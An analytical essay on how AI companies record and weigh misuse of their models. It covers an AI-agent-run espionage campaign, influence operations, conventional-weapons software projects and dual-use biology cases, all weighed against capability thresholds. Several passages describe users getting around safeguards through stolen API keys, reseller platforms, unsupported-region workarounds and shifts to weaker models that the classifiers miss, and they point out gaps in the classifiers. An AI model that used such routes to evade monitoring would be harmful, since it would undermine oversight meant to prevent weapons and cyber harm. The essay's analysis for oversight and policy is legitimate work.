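ATT&CK could describe each step of the campaign but not how an AI agent joined them together. The catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack, decides where to go next, or acts without human approval. The same attack would therefore produce the same list of entries whether it was carried out by a large team or by one person with an AI agent. The researchers were looking for behaviour that the catalogue already named, so the fact that all 13,873 observations fitted existing categories is not evidence that the categories are sufficient.

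Guru and colleagues propose new categories that would apply across the existing tactics and record this kind of autonomy. Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE, the organisation that maintains the catalogue, and is developing its own signals for detecting autonomous attacks. New categories would make trends harder to study, because autonomous attacks would seem to begin on the day the category appears unless someone rereads the old case summaries.

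Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's score to how the attackers used Claude as an agent, but the published formula doesn't isolate that cause. The campaign scored 100, which requires full marks on all three components, so it must also have received the maximum for the attackers themselves and for the consequences. An equally autonomous campaign that didn't breach any important target could have scored much lower, even though Claude had shown nearly the same abilities.

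The case is stronger evidence about capability than the average of all 832 scores, because one well-documented success can show that an ability exists no matter how the researchers chose their sample. This case shows that Claude could carry out most of an intrusion inside software that capable attackers had built, but not that a beginner could have done the same.

That limitation has since weakened. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic found that the campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of the software GTG-1002 had to build.

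### Did attackers become more dangerous?

Guru and colleagues take the rise from 33% to 56% as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Detection determines which accounts Anthropic finds and documents well enough to include. It also affects the scores, because the impact component uses the output of safety classifiers, and Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the risk rating. A more sensitive classifier could therefore raise the score of a user whose behaviour hadn't changed.

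The share of accounts above the boundary between low and medium risk rose from 33% in one half of the study to 56% in the other. The boundary must therefore lie near the middle of the distribution, so scores needed to rise less than these percentages might suggest. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumption, since the study gives no such figure), an average rise of about six points would be enough to produce this change.

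Some other results do suggest a real change. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, which is evidence against investigators simply having written fuller summaries later on. Searching for user accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while building attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are modest, but they all fit a shift towards activity inside victims' networks. A general increase in sensitivity wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but a classifier aimed at later stages of an attack would.

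Rescoring the accounts from the first six months with the latest classifiers would show how much of the rise came from changes in scoring, but it couldn't recover accounts that the earlier safeguards missed.

Later editions of the study will be even harder to compare with this one. Anthropic has used the results to expand its classifiers towards techniques associated with high scores, so it should now catch more high-scoring users even if their numbers stay the same. Its models also refuse more. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the generally available models block most cyber work, while vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions. The records of more banned accounts will therefore show refusals, which reveal little about what the model can do. Misuse by someone with verified access would reveal more,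 because the model would block less of it.

The study also treats each account as one attacker, which is a simplification. In the September report, Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the customer. One attacker can spread a campaign across many customers' accounts, each of which may look less serious than the whole campaign.

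The 832 accounts have no comparison group of similar users working without AI. Guru and colleagues sometimes write of "uplift", but their score measures how much the model could contribute to a request, not how far the user would have got without it. Verizon's analysis provides some indirect evidence about the latter. Its researchers counted how many known attack programs already used each technique the banned users asked about. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that at most one known program used them. Most of what people sought from Claude was therefore already available in some form.

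Verizon also compared the requests with real breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques that Claude's users sought for getting into a network, but the share of breaches in Verizon's records that began with phishing has barely changed over several years. AI help with phishing may therefore not be making attacks on organisations more successful. Verizon's data doesn't cover fraud against individuals, so AI could still be helping there.

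These checks lower the estimate of uplift, but not to zero. A beginner may be unable to use any of the 55 existing programs, or to combine several in one attack. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up familiar methods. That can still be considerable uplift for an attacker who would otherwise have needed to hire people.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic tries to judge uplift more directly in the September report, where it describes individual operations from December 2025 to August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers this in terms of "speed, scale, and depth". The report gives striking figures for the first two:

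- **Speed:** Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.
- **Scale:** The hacker who used stolen API keys tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them, apparently working alone.

Depth is harder to define, but it seems to cover both how far attackers get into a system and how much specialist knowledge they can draw on. The clearest example is a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates. It set up automated searches for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

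Each figure describes what happened with AI. The comparison with what would have happened without it relies on the investigators' judgement that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. They study attackers for a living and may well be right, but their judgement doesn't measure how much AI helped. Claude would have doubled the speed of the cloud intrusion if a similar one took six hours without AI, or made it ten times as fast if it took 30.

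The definition also differs from the one used for capability thresholds. Harm depends on the victim as well as on the attacker's abilities. The same three-hour intrusion does far more harm at a company that stores millions of payment records than at one that stores none, even when the model gives the attacker the same help.

Anthropic cautions that autonomy and harm are separate. Several of the most serious compromises in the report came from operations in which a person directed every step. This complicates the June study's view that an attacker's ability to build autonomous systems is the most durable sign of high risk. The damage may matter more to a trust-and-safety team deciding which case to handle first, but a preparedness team would care about the autonomy even if the operation had done little damage. It shows what the model can do without an expert directing it.

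The investigators also found no operation that depended on an entirely new kind of technique, which agrees with Verizon's result. But some attackers found previously unknown flaws in particular products. Such a flaw can be valuable to an attacker even if the method for exploiting it is familiar, so the absence of new techniques doesn't mean that Claude contributed nothing new.

A stronger estimate would compare the same group before and after it adopted AI. Investigators could measure the time from first entry to theft in a group's older and recent operations, then do the same for groups that show no sign of using AI. Including those groups would help separate AI's effect from general improvements in hacking tools. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the groups that adopt AI first may already have been improving fastest.

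### A score without a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, so even a perfect measure of cyber uplift could not be used to judge whether a model had crossed one. The blogger thezvi called it odd that the August 2026 *Risk Report* left cyber risks out of its main threat models, but acknowledged the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

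Other companies' policies commonly include cyber thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, gives help with cyberattacks as one of its examples of what capability thresholds cover. Anthropic has acted on cyber risk without such a threshold. It blocks dangerous requests in real time, restricts advanced access to vetted users, and studied the offensive abilities of its most capable model before considering a wider release. The risk score helps with blocking by showing staff which behaviour their filters should catch. But no score obliges Anthropic to reconsider a judgement about what its models can do.

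OpenAI could use records like these as evidence about its High level, which covers automated operations against reasonably hardened targets. The espionage campaign is the kind of case that could count towards that level if it involved one of OpenAI's own models. The preparedness team would need to know how many of the steps the model completed without help, how well the victims had defended themselves, and which model the attackers used, but it couldn't learn any of this from a score of 100.

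Among Anthropic's cases, the espionage group's automated search for unknown flaws comes closest to the Critical level, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting such flaws without human help. But people designed the search and chose its targets, some of its more than a dozen findings were only possible flaws, and it tested its attack code on laboratory copies of the products. A preparedness team could find these details in the written case study, so the case studies are better evidence for a threshold than the scores.

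## Influence operations and conventional weapons: enforcement without a threshold

OpenAI has a capability threshold for cyberattacks, so records of such attacks could in principle change a decision there. It has no threshold for influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public debate or political decisions. Anthropic has none for conventional weapons such as rockets and armed drones. Each company still investigates the harm for which it has no threshold, closes accounts over it and publishes detailed cases.

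### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* graded persuasion as one of its risks. A model would reach the top level, Critical, if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said under that version that it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, so a high persuasion grade could have held up a release.

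OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which it sets in casualties or economic damage.
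4. **Net new:** nobody could achieve the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

In a brief explanation, OpenAI says it believes many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of content, and concludes that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, as the ways to deal with persuasion instead.

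OpenAI doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails. It refers to its definition of severe harm, and severity is an obvious difficulty because the damage from a smear campaign or a distorted election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. The only technical ground thezvi could find was the fifth criterion, which thezvi rejects. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to stop it, so they might never undo a harm that looked reversible. thezvi also objects to tracking only dangers that can already be named and measured, since the purpose of such a framework is to follow risks long before they become problems. Other experts were divided about the revision as a whole. Several praised its clearer risk categories, according to Fortune, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

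Propaganda is old, but influence operations could still meet the fourth criterion, because OpenAI's wording also covers an outcome that is new for a particular kind of attacker or at a particular cost. A network that one person can run but that used to need a large staff might qualify, and misuse investigators are well placed to notice it. Thezvi worries about a model that can talk almost anyone into anything. Investigators are much less likely to notice that danger, because the model might persuade its own users in private conversations, while investigators of influence operations mostly look for people who mass-produce posts.

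### Two cases from OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes an accidental experiment. In an operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food", a user connected with the pro-Russian media network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57.

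The same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, so model quality can't explain the gap in views. One tweet got about 2,600 times as many views as the other, and its account had about 725 times as many followers. If views rise in proportion to followers, everything else, including the wording, accounts for a factor of less than four. OpenAI also concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. But the batch contained no tweets written by people, so it can't show whether ChatGPT did better or worse than Rybar's own staff would have.

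In the other case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

This gives some evidence of what an attacker did without the model, which most enforcement data lacks. The attacker evidently did not need ChatGPT's help with planning to run the campaign. The campaign also seems to have reached almost nobody. On one YouTube channel the most popular video had four views by late November, and no meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had more than 108. But the case is a poor control group, because the user described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese AI models,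 so the campaign may still have used AI. It is also unknown how the campaign would have fared if ChatGPT had agreed to help.

### Why spread is not uplift

OpenAI grades many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed in *The Breakout Scale* so that investigators could compare operations as soon as they found them. The scale relies on what outsiders can observe, mainly how many platforms and communities the content reached and who repeated it.

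OpenAI still uses the scale. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put a Chinese campaign called "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One. In October, OpenAI put "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America, in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic's September threat report also uses the scale.

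| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs": comments and cartoons from ChatGPT, with little or no engagement |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, which used Claude to write and rewrite articles |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food" |
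| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | "Trolling Stone": comments and articles defending an alleged cult leader, some of which appeared on Argentine news sites |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it | "Dark Clark" |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of the cases discussed here |

The operation with the highest rating made little use of AI for its propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the Russian group used a sham research centre as cover. Bot Mutiny reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content with it. They also used it for some forgeries, including fake leaked documents. But Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops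 that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of the centre's published material was apparently original research by local employees, who didn't know they were working for Russians.

The French agency relied on AI much more. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on its sites, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts. Claude may have saved the agency a lot of labour, but the operation stayed in Category Two because hardly anyone seems to have read the articles. The scale doesn't consistently track audience size either. "Trolling Stone" rated higher than "Fish Food" because a few regional news sites carried its articles. Yet its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, while Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers.

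If "Dark Clark" would have reached Category Five without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT provided no uplift in spread, however much time it saved on paperwork. The scale was not designed to measure uplift. Brookings, which published it, presents it as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that only such changes, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation, can show influence rigorously. That standard is hard to meet for investigators who can see only an account and some public posts, but a preparedness team would have to meet something like it.

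The scale can also miss operations that don't need a large audience. Some of the Chinese user's reports claimed that harassment had driven dissidents to post less or give up entirely. If that is true, a few messages sent directly to one person did more harm than thousands of unread posts. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that would cover individual conversations with AI and infiltration of communities, and assess uplift.

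### Six weapons cases at Anthropic

Anthropic treats conventional weapons as a new category of misuse in its September 2026 report. It describes six cases.

| Users | What they sought from Claude | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Software for guided rockets and missiles | A test firing that apparently failed |
| A China-based user, probably associated with a defence manufacturer | A specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |
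| Freelancers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation, with code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| A China-based military researcher | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, with targets in Taiwan added midway |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Help buying dual-use goods through other countries | Tender documents and requests to suppliers |
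| A China-based defence-intelligence editor | Research on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings intended for senior officials |

A table of bans could miscount the weapons work in these cases. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone group and found that eight had done only ordinary freelance work, so closing all nine would add nine bans for one account's weapons work. It banned the anti-torpedo user under both its regional policy and its usage policy, so a table with only one reason per account might not list the case as weapons work.

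In the four development cases, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, unlike the novices in most thresholds for known biological weapons. The Yemeni cell used Claude in place of human software engineers, assigning one instance to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. This resembles Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which, as Constantin notes, now depends on whether AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. But that threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons, and software engineers are far easier to find than the specialists it concerns.

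### Grading a project by its readiness

Anthropic grades the drone swarm's progress by Technology Readiness Levels, a scale NASA developed to judge how close a technology is to use. The scale runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in real operations. In between, the technology has to work in the laboratory, then in a realistic environment, and then as a prototype under operational conditions.

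For the Yemeni cell, Anthropic uses a related diagram called the systems engineering V. One side runs down from the requirements for the whole system to its individual parts, and the other runs back up as engineers assemble and test those parts. The cell had reached the testing side, at least for its rocket. It fired one, and within hours its members returned to ask Claude to help work out what had gone wrong.

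The failed firing also shows how readiness levels work. A successful prototype flight in realistic conditions would support a level of about 6 or 7, but a failed flight supports a level no higher than that of the last successful test, which for software might be a simulation at level 4 or 5. (These ratings are illustrative, not Anthropic's.) Either way, a readiness level is more informative than a ban, because it distinguishes a team that has written a proposal from one that is firing rockets.

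Like the Breakout Scale, however, it rates the project, not the model's contribution. An experienced team could reach level 6 without AI, and a beginner with excellent help could remain at level 3 for lack of materials. The failure could also have come from either the software that Claude helped write or parts it had nothing to do with, and Anthropic acknowledges that it saw only some of the programme. As with the hacking groups, estimating uplift would require comparing the cell's pace with its earlier pace or with that of similar groups working without AI.

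The grade also stops being current once Anthropic closes the accounts. The cell had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so it could continue its work and reach a higher level without Anthropic seeing it.

### Tests developed alongside the cases

On 10 September 2026, the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, published the tests it had developed alongside the threat report. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers two kinds of task, finding people and writing software for weapons.

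In one test of their ability to find people, models had to work out where 6,000 social media photographs were taken, without search tools or location data. In another, they had to work out where each of 1,697 Twitter users lived, using a week of that user's posts and a restricted search tool. In a third, they had to identify which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person and sort the accounts by how much they would interest an investigator. Claude Mythos Preview assessed a typical sample of 37,000 words in about 11 minutes, while a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read it.

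For the weapons tasks, each model wrote software for a small simulated drone, received the results of a test flight, revised its code and tried again, usually up to 12 times. The drone had to reach a vehicle, drop an object on a target or navigate with unreliable GPS. The researchers varied the difficulty, for instance by making the vehicle move or blend into its surroundings.

| Model | Median error in locating photographs | Hits on a parked, easily visible vehicle | Hits across all nine vehicle settings |
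|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 53% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, downloadable) | 385 km | 15% | 1.6% |

The best human players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 km, so the two Mythos models appear better than experts at this. The comparison is rough, because the players saw street scenes and could look around in them. The models differed much less at locating people from their posts, with median errors between 20 and 31 km.

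The drone results are more mixed. Each figure for the parked vehicle comes from 60 launches grouped into five trials, so the ten-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance. The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is far too large to be. Every model could usually drop an object close to a stationary target. With a weaving target and gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded in 28% of flights and no other model exceeded 7%. When GPS failed on the final approach, Opus 5 ended within five metres of its destination about a third of the time. No model succeeded at the hardest navigation setting.

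Anthropic uses the misuse cases to show that the threat is real and the tests to show how quickly models are improving. This is sensible because six selected cases can't establish a trend, and simulated tests leave open whether anyone wants the help. Anthropic regards the test scores as a lower bound because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. The misuse cases support this reading. All the Claude models in the weapons cases were below the Mythos class, but users still got practical work out of them because the users could supply the engineering judgement, hardware and real tests that a model working alone lacked.

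The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure uplift directly. They could come much closer by having engineers with and without Claude attempt the same drone task in the existing simulator. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its bioweapons planning trial.

They also set no score at which Anthropic must act. The company responded to the misuse by adding classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives. But if its next model hit the vehicle on 90% of launches in every setting, no published threshold would require stronger safeguards before release.

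### Should recurring misuse create new thresholds?

OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold, and Anthropic built tests for conventional weapons without adopting a threshold. The argument for leaving both areas without thresholds is that thresholds have serious consequences. At OpenAI, a model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical capability can require a halt to further development. OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention. It would be hard to defend halting a model's development over its skill at writing propaganda, since most of that propaganda goes unread.

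Recurrence is also an unreliable reason to create a threshold, because the number of cases found depends partly on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's new weapons classifiers should uncover more cases next year even if the number of people attempting misuse stays the same. A rule that created a threshold after ten cases, for example, would give a company that looks less hard a reason not to look harder.

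On the other hand, a documented case is close to the best possible evidence that a threat is plausible, and waiting for severe harm defeats the purpose of preparing for it. Judged by OpenAI's five criteria, conventional weapons have a stronger case for a threshold than persuasion does. The Yemeni cell wanted a missile with a range of more than 2,000 km, so a path to mass casualties is easy to describe. The harm would be immediate, and Anthropic has shown that it can measure some of the relevant abilities. But the outcome might not be net new, because states already build such weapons and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing to remain important constraints for smaller groups.

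Recurring misuse is therefore a good reason to reconsider whether a threshold is needed, but it is not enough to justify creating one. OpenAI already has a suitable intermediate status, the "Research Category", for which it commits to developing threat models and tests and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the results justify a change of practice. Anthropic could make the same commitments for conventional weapons, where much of the testing has already begun.

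Persuasion needs that status more, because there is less evidence to review. OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations for its tracked categories with each major release, but persuasion is no longer a tracked category. The company says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but the framework doesn't require it to report its findings. The public record therefore consists mainly of threat reports and Breakout ratings, and the ratings could stay low even if the models became much more persuasive.

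## Five biology cases and the threat model they bear on

Anthropic has both capability thresholds and detailed misuse cases for biology, so its records could in principle change a judgement about a model. Its September 2026 report describes five users whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before. It withholds the names of the countries and institutions because the users are working scientists, and it does not assert that any of them intended harm.

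The users in all five cases seem to have been trained researchers backed by an institution or a state programme. These cases therefore bear mainly on the novel-weapons threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams, and much less on the known-weapons threshold, which concerns people with basic training.

### The users and the help they received

| Case | Apparent user | Claude model | What the classifier did | Stated reason for the ban | Anthropic's estimate of uplift |
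|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Virologists planning work at a military institute, using an intermediary platform | Not stated | Blocked the grant application | None specific to the case | None given |
| Bird flu | A researcher at a credible institution in an unsupported region | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models | None specific to the case | Limited, mainly clerical |
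| Orthopoxviruses | A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Opus 5 | Let the work through | None specific to the case | None given |
| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Not stated | Let most of the work through | Evading regional restrictions | None given |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national research programme | Not stated | Let most of the work through | Violating the regional policy | None given |

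The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape immunity. Such research can support vaccine development, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in regions where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

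Claude contributed nothing to the blocked application, but it later helped edit papers describing the research results. Anthropic infers from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Claude also wrote much of the platform's software, work that a biology classifier would have been unlikely to block. The platform's customers could still get answers from a rival company's more permissive model, so the block probably hindered them less than it would have if Claude had been the only model available.

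In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. The strains involved have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread efficiently between people. The researcher's plan was at an early stage. Anthropic judged from the labels on the researcher's data that the researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus.

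This is the only one of the five cases for which Anthropic estimates uplift. It describes the help as "primarily clerical assistance" with data analysis, ideas for studies and study design. "Clerical" is a strange word for study design, which is usually a skilled part of research. Anthropic based its estimate on a close reading of the exchanges and on what it already knew about the two models, which can't do biology research at an expert level. It had no similar researcher working without Claude for comparison. Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to Anthropic's weakest class of models, and Anthropic expects a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

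In the orthopoxvirus case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The applicants wanted to identify genes that help these viruses evade the immune system, and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system.

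The draft took only an hour, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the applicant would have needed without Claude or whether the draft was any good. An experienced virologist might have written a better one in two weeks, in which case Claude would have saved time. Or the virologist might never have thought of the hypothesis, in which case Claude would have supplied expertise. Only supplying expertise comes close to what the novel-weapons threshold describes.

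In the venom case, the researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of molecules from venomous animals and then to build software to optimise their properties. The stated aim was to find new medicines such as painkillers, but some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis and derive from toxins under export controls. In the toxin case, the researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins computationally, also largely for medical purposes. The researcher had Claude help write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of certain agents vague.

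### How the records conceal the biology

Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers in May 2026, in the same half-year as the 11.4 million bans it reported. It did not break that total down by reason. If it had, both researchers would appear under unsupported regions, along with people in those regions who only wanted help with homework. A count of classifier hits would also largely miss them, because the classifier let most of their work through.

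For the other three cases, Anthropic says only that it banned the accounts. Since users in all five cases got around its access controls, it could have recorded every ban as a regional violation. A table of bans by reason might therefore list anywhere from zero to three of these cases under biology.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it relied on the regional rule. One plausible explanation is that a user's location is much easier to establish than a toxin researcher's intent. The rule also lets Anthropic close an account without accusing a scientist of making weapons. That is a reasonable way to enforce the rules, but it means the recorded reason reflects what was easiest to prove, which may not be what worried the investigators.

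Recording a secondary reason for each ban would help only if the user had broken a second rule, as the anti-torpedo user had. Anthropic doesn't say that the venom or toxin researcher broke any rule about biological weapons. To preserve the finding, a case record would need a separate field for the subject of the work, regardless of which rule the user broke. It would also need to include the model used and the kind of help it gave.

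The ban table shows no biology, but news coverage could mislead readers in the opposite direction by suggesting that Anthropic had found weapons programmes, which it never claimed. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used the company's models to develop such weapons. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported more carefully that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of a scientist attempting to use Claude for nefarious purposes.

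### Why the classifier let the work through

The classifier did not malfunction in the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin cases. Anthropic designed it to keep novices from getting the information needed to make known weapons with catastrophic potential. The orthopoxvirus application focused on weakening a virus, and the other two researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

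This narrow focus goes back to the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes classifiers that block "a narrow class of potentially harmful information". In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't extended the classifiers to every use that might matter for novel weapons. Doing so could slow beneficial research in the life sciences, and Anthropic was unsure whether any restrictions could make the risk very low without unacceptable downsides.

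A lack of classifier hits is therefore some evidence that novices aren't getting help with known weapons, but almost no evidence about whether trained researchers are getting help with something new. Even if the filter worked perfectly, it would be a mistake to use the same hits to judge both thresholds.

Anthropic has since put broader restrictions on its strongest public models, beginning with Claude Fable 5. These should reduce the help such users get, but they will also change the records. The bird flu researcher used weaker models because the classifiers blocked this kind of work on stronger ones. If others do the same, the cases that investigators can study in detail will increasingly involve models well below a threshold, while records for the strongest models will consist mostly of refusals.

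Anthropic concludes from these cases that no classifier can block all the harmful uses of advanced biology while allowing all the beneficial ones, because technical questions don't reliably reveal a user's intent. Anthropic proposes to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users, and to retain enough data to detect misuse. Verification would also improve the evidence, since investigators would know from the start which institution a researcher belonged to.

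### Interest, access, attempt and contribution

A preparedness team that uses these cases to judge a threshold has to separate four questions: whether the relevant people want help from AI, whether they can get it, whether they are trying to make a weapon, and whether the model makes a difference.

The cases are most informative about researchers' interest in using American models. The chikungunya case is the clearest example, because the platform's developer described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals and built the service around their needs. Researchers in the other cases also went to some trouble to use American models despite restrictions. This does not by itself show interest in weapons, since biologists everywhere want good AI tools, and those in unsupported regions have to break Anthropic's rules to use Claude even for cancer research.

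Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning they could serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to meaningfully speeding up the research.

This sweep is more useful than a ban total because it counts research efforts and covers a fixed period. But multiplying 35 by 12 wouldn't give an annual figure, because a year-long project would appear in every month's count. Anthropic doesn't give the number of efforts with dual-use potential, and it isn't clear whether the 35 include any of the five published cases. The sweep also covers only activity Anthropic could connect to an institution, and a secret weapons programme would presumably hide that connection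 more carefully than a university would.

The cases show that bans are often temporary and that safeguards affect which model a person can use. The chikungunya platform regained access within days. The bird flu researcher had weeks of access, but only to weak models. The orthopoxvirus applicant reached Opus 5 through an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. That account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so investigators had to pick out the applicant's one hour of work from all the others' activity.

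None of the cases shows that anyone tried to make a weapon. The bird flu case comes closest in practical terms, because the researcher planned to create viruses with greater pandemic potential and probably had the materials. But scientists also do such work to recognise dangerous strains early. The toxin researcher's request for vague progress reports is suspicious, although a scientist might also ask for them to protect unpublished work or to keep sensitive information from a commercial AI service.

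The researchers themselves might not know whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A Biopreparat scientist with access to Claude might have sincerely asked the same questions about vaccines as an honest vaccine researcher elsewhere. The innocent tone of a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the programme behind it is innocent, and equally weak evidence that it is developing weapons, since far more people study vaccines than make weapons.

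The orthopoxvirus case shows the most substantial help from a strong model. In the venom case, Claude helped build a tool that its user can keep using after a ban. Claude's help in the bird flu case was probably modest. These judgements are about help with research and don't measure how much closer Claude brought anyone to a weapon.

Anthropic draws a suitably limited conclusion from the cases. It takes them as evidence that state actors of concern are connected with significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls, but not that biological threats uplifted by Claude are imminent.

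### The chain of probabilities for novel weapons

Anthropic's risk reports contain a simple threat model to test the cases against. In February, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced group to attempt to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, succeed in developing it, and then deploy it, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic called each step plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely, but gave no numbers.

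The August 2026 edition does, according to the review by thezvi. It puts the chance that each threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%. An attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. If *n* is the number of actors and *a*, *s* and *u* are the probabilities of attempt, success and use, then

risk per decade ≈ *n* × *a* × *s* × *u*.

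The approximation is close when the result is small. The review gives Anthropic's totals as 1 in 50 per decade at the high end and 1 in 20,000 at the low end. thezvi asks how many actors Anthropic had in mind. Both totals are exactly ten times the risk from one actor, which suggests about ten actors.

| Values used | Attempt | Success | Use per decade | Risk from one actor | Risk from ten actors |
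|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
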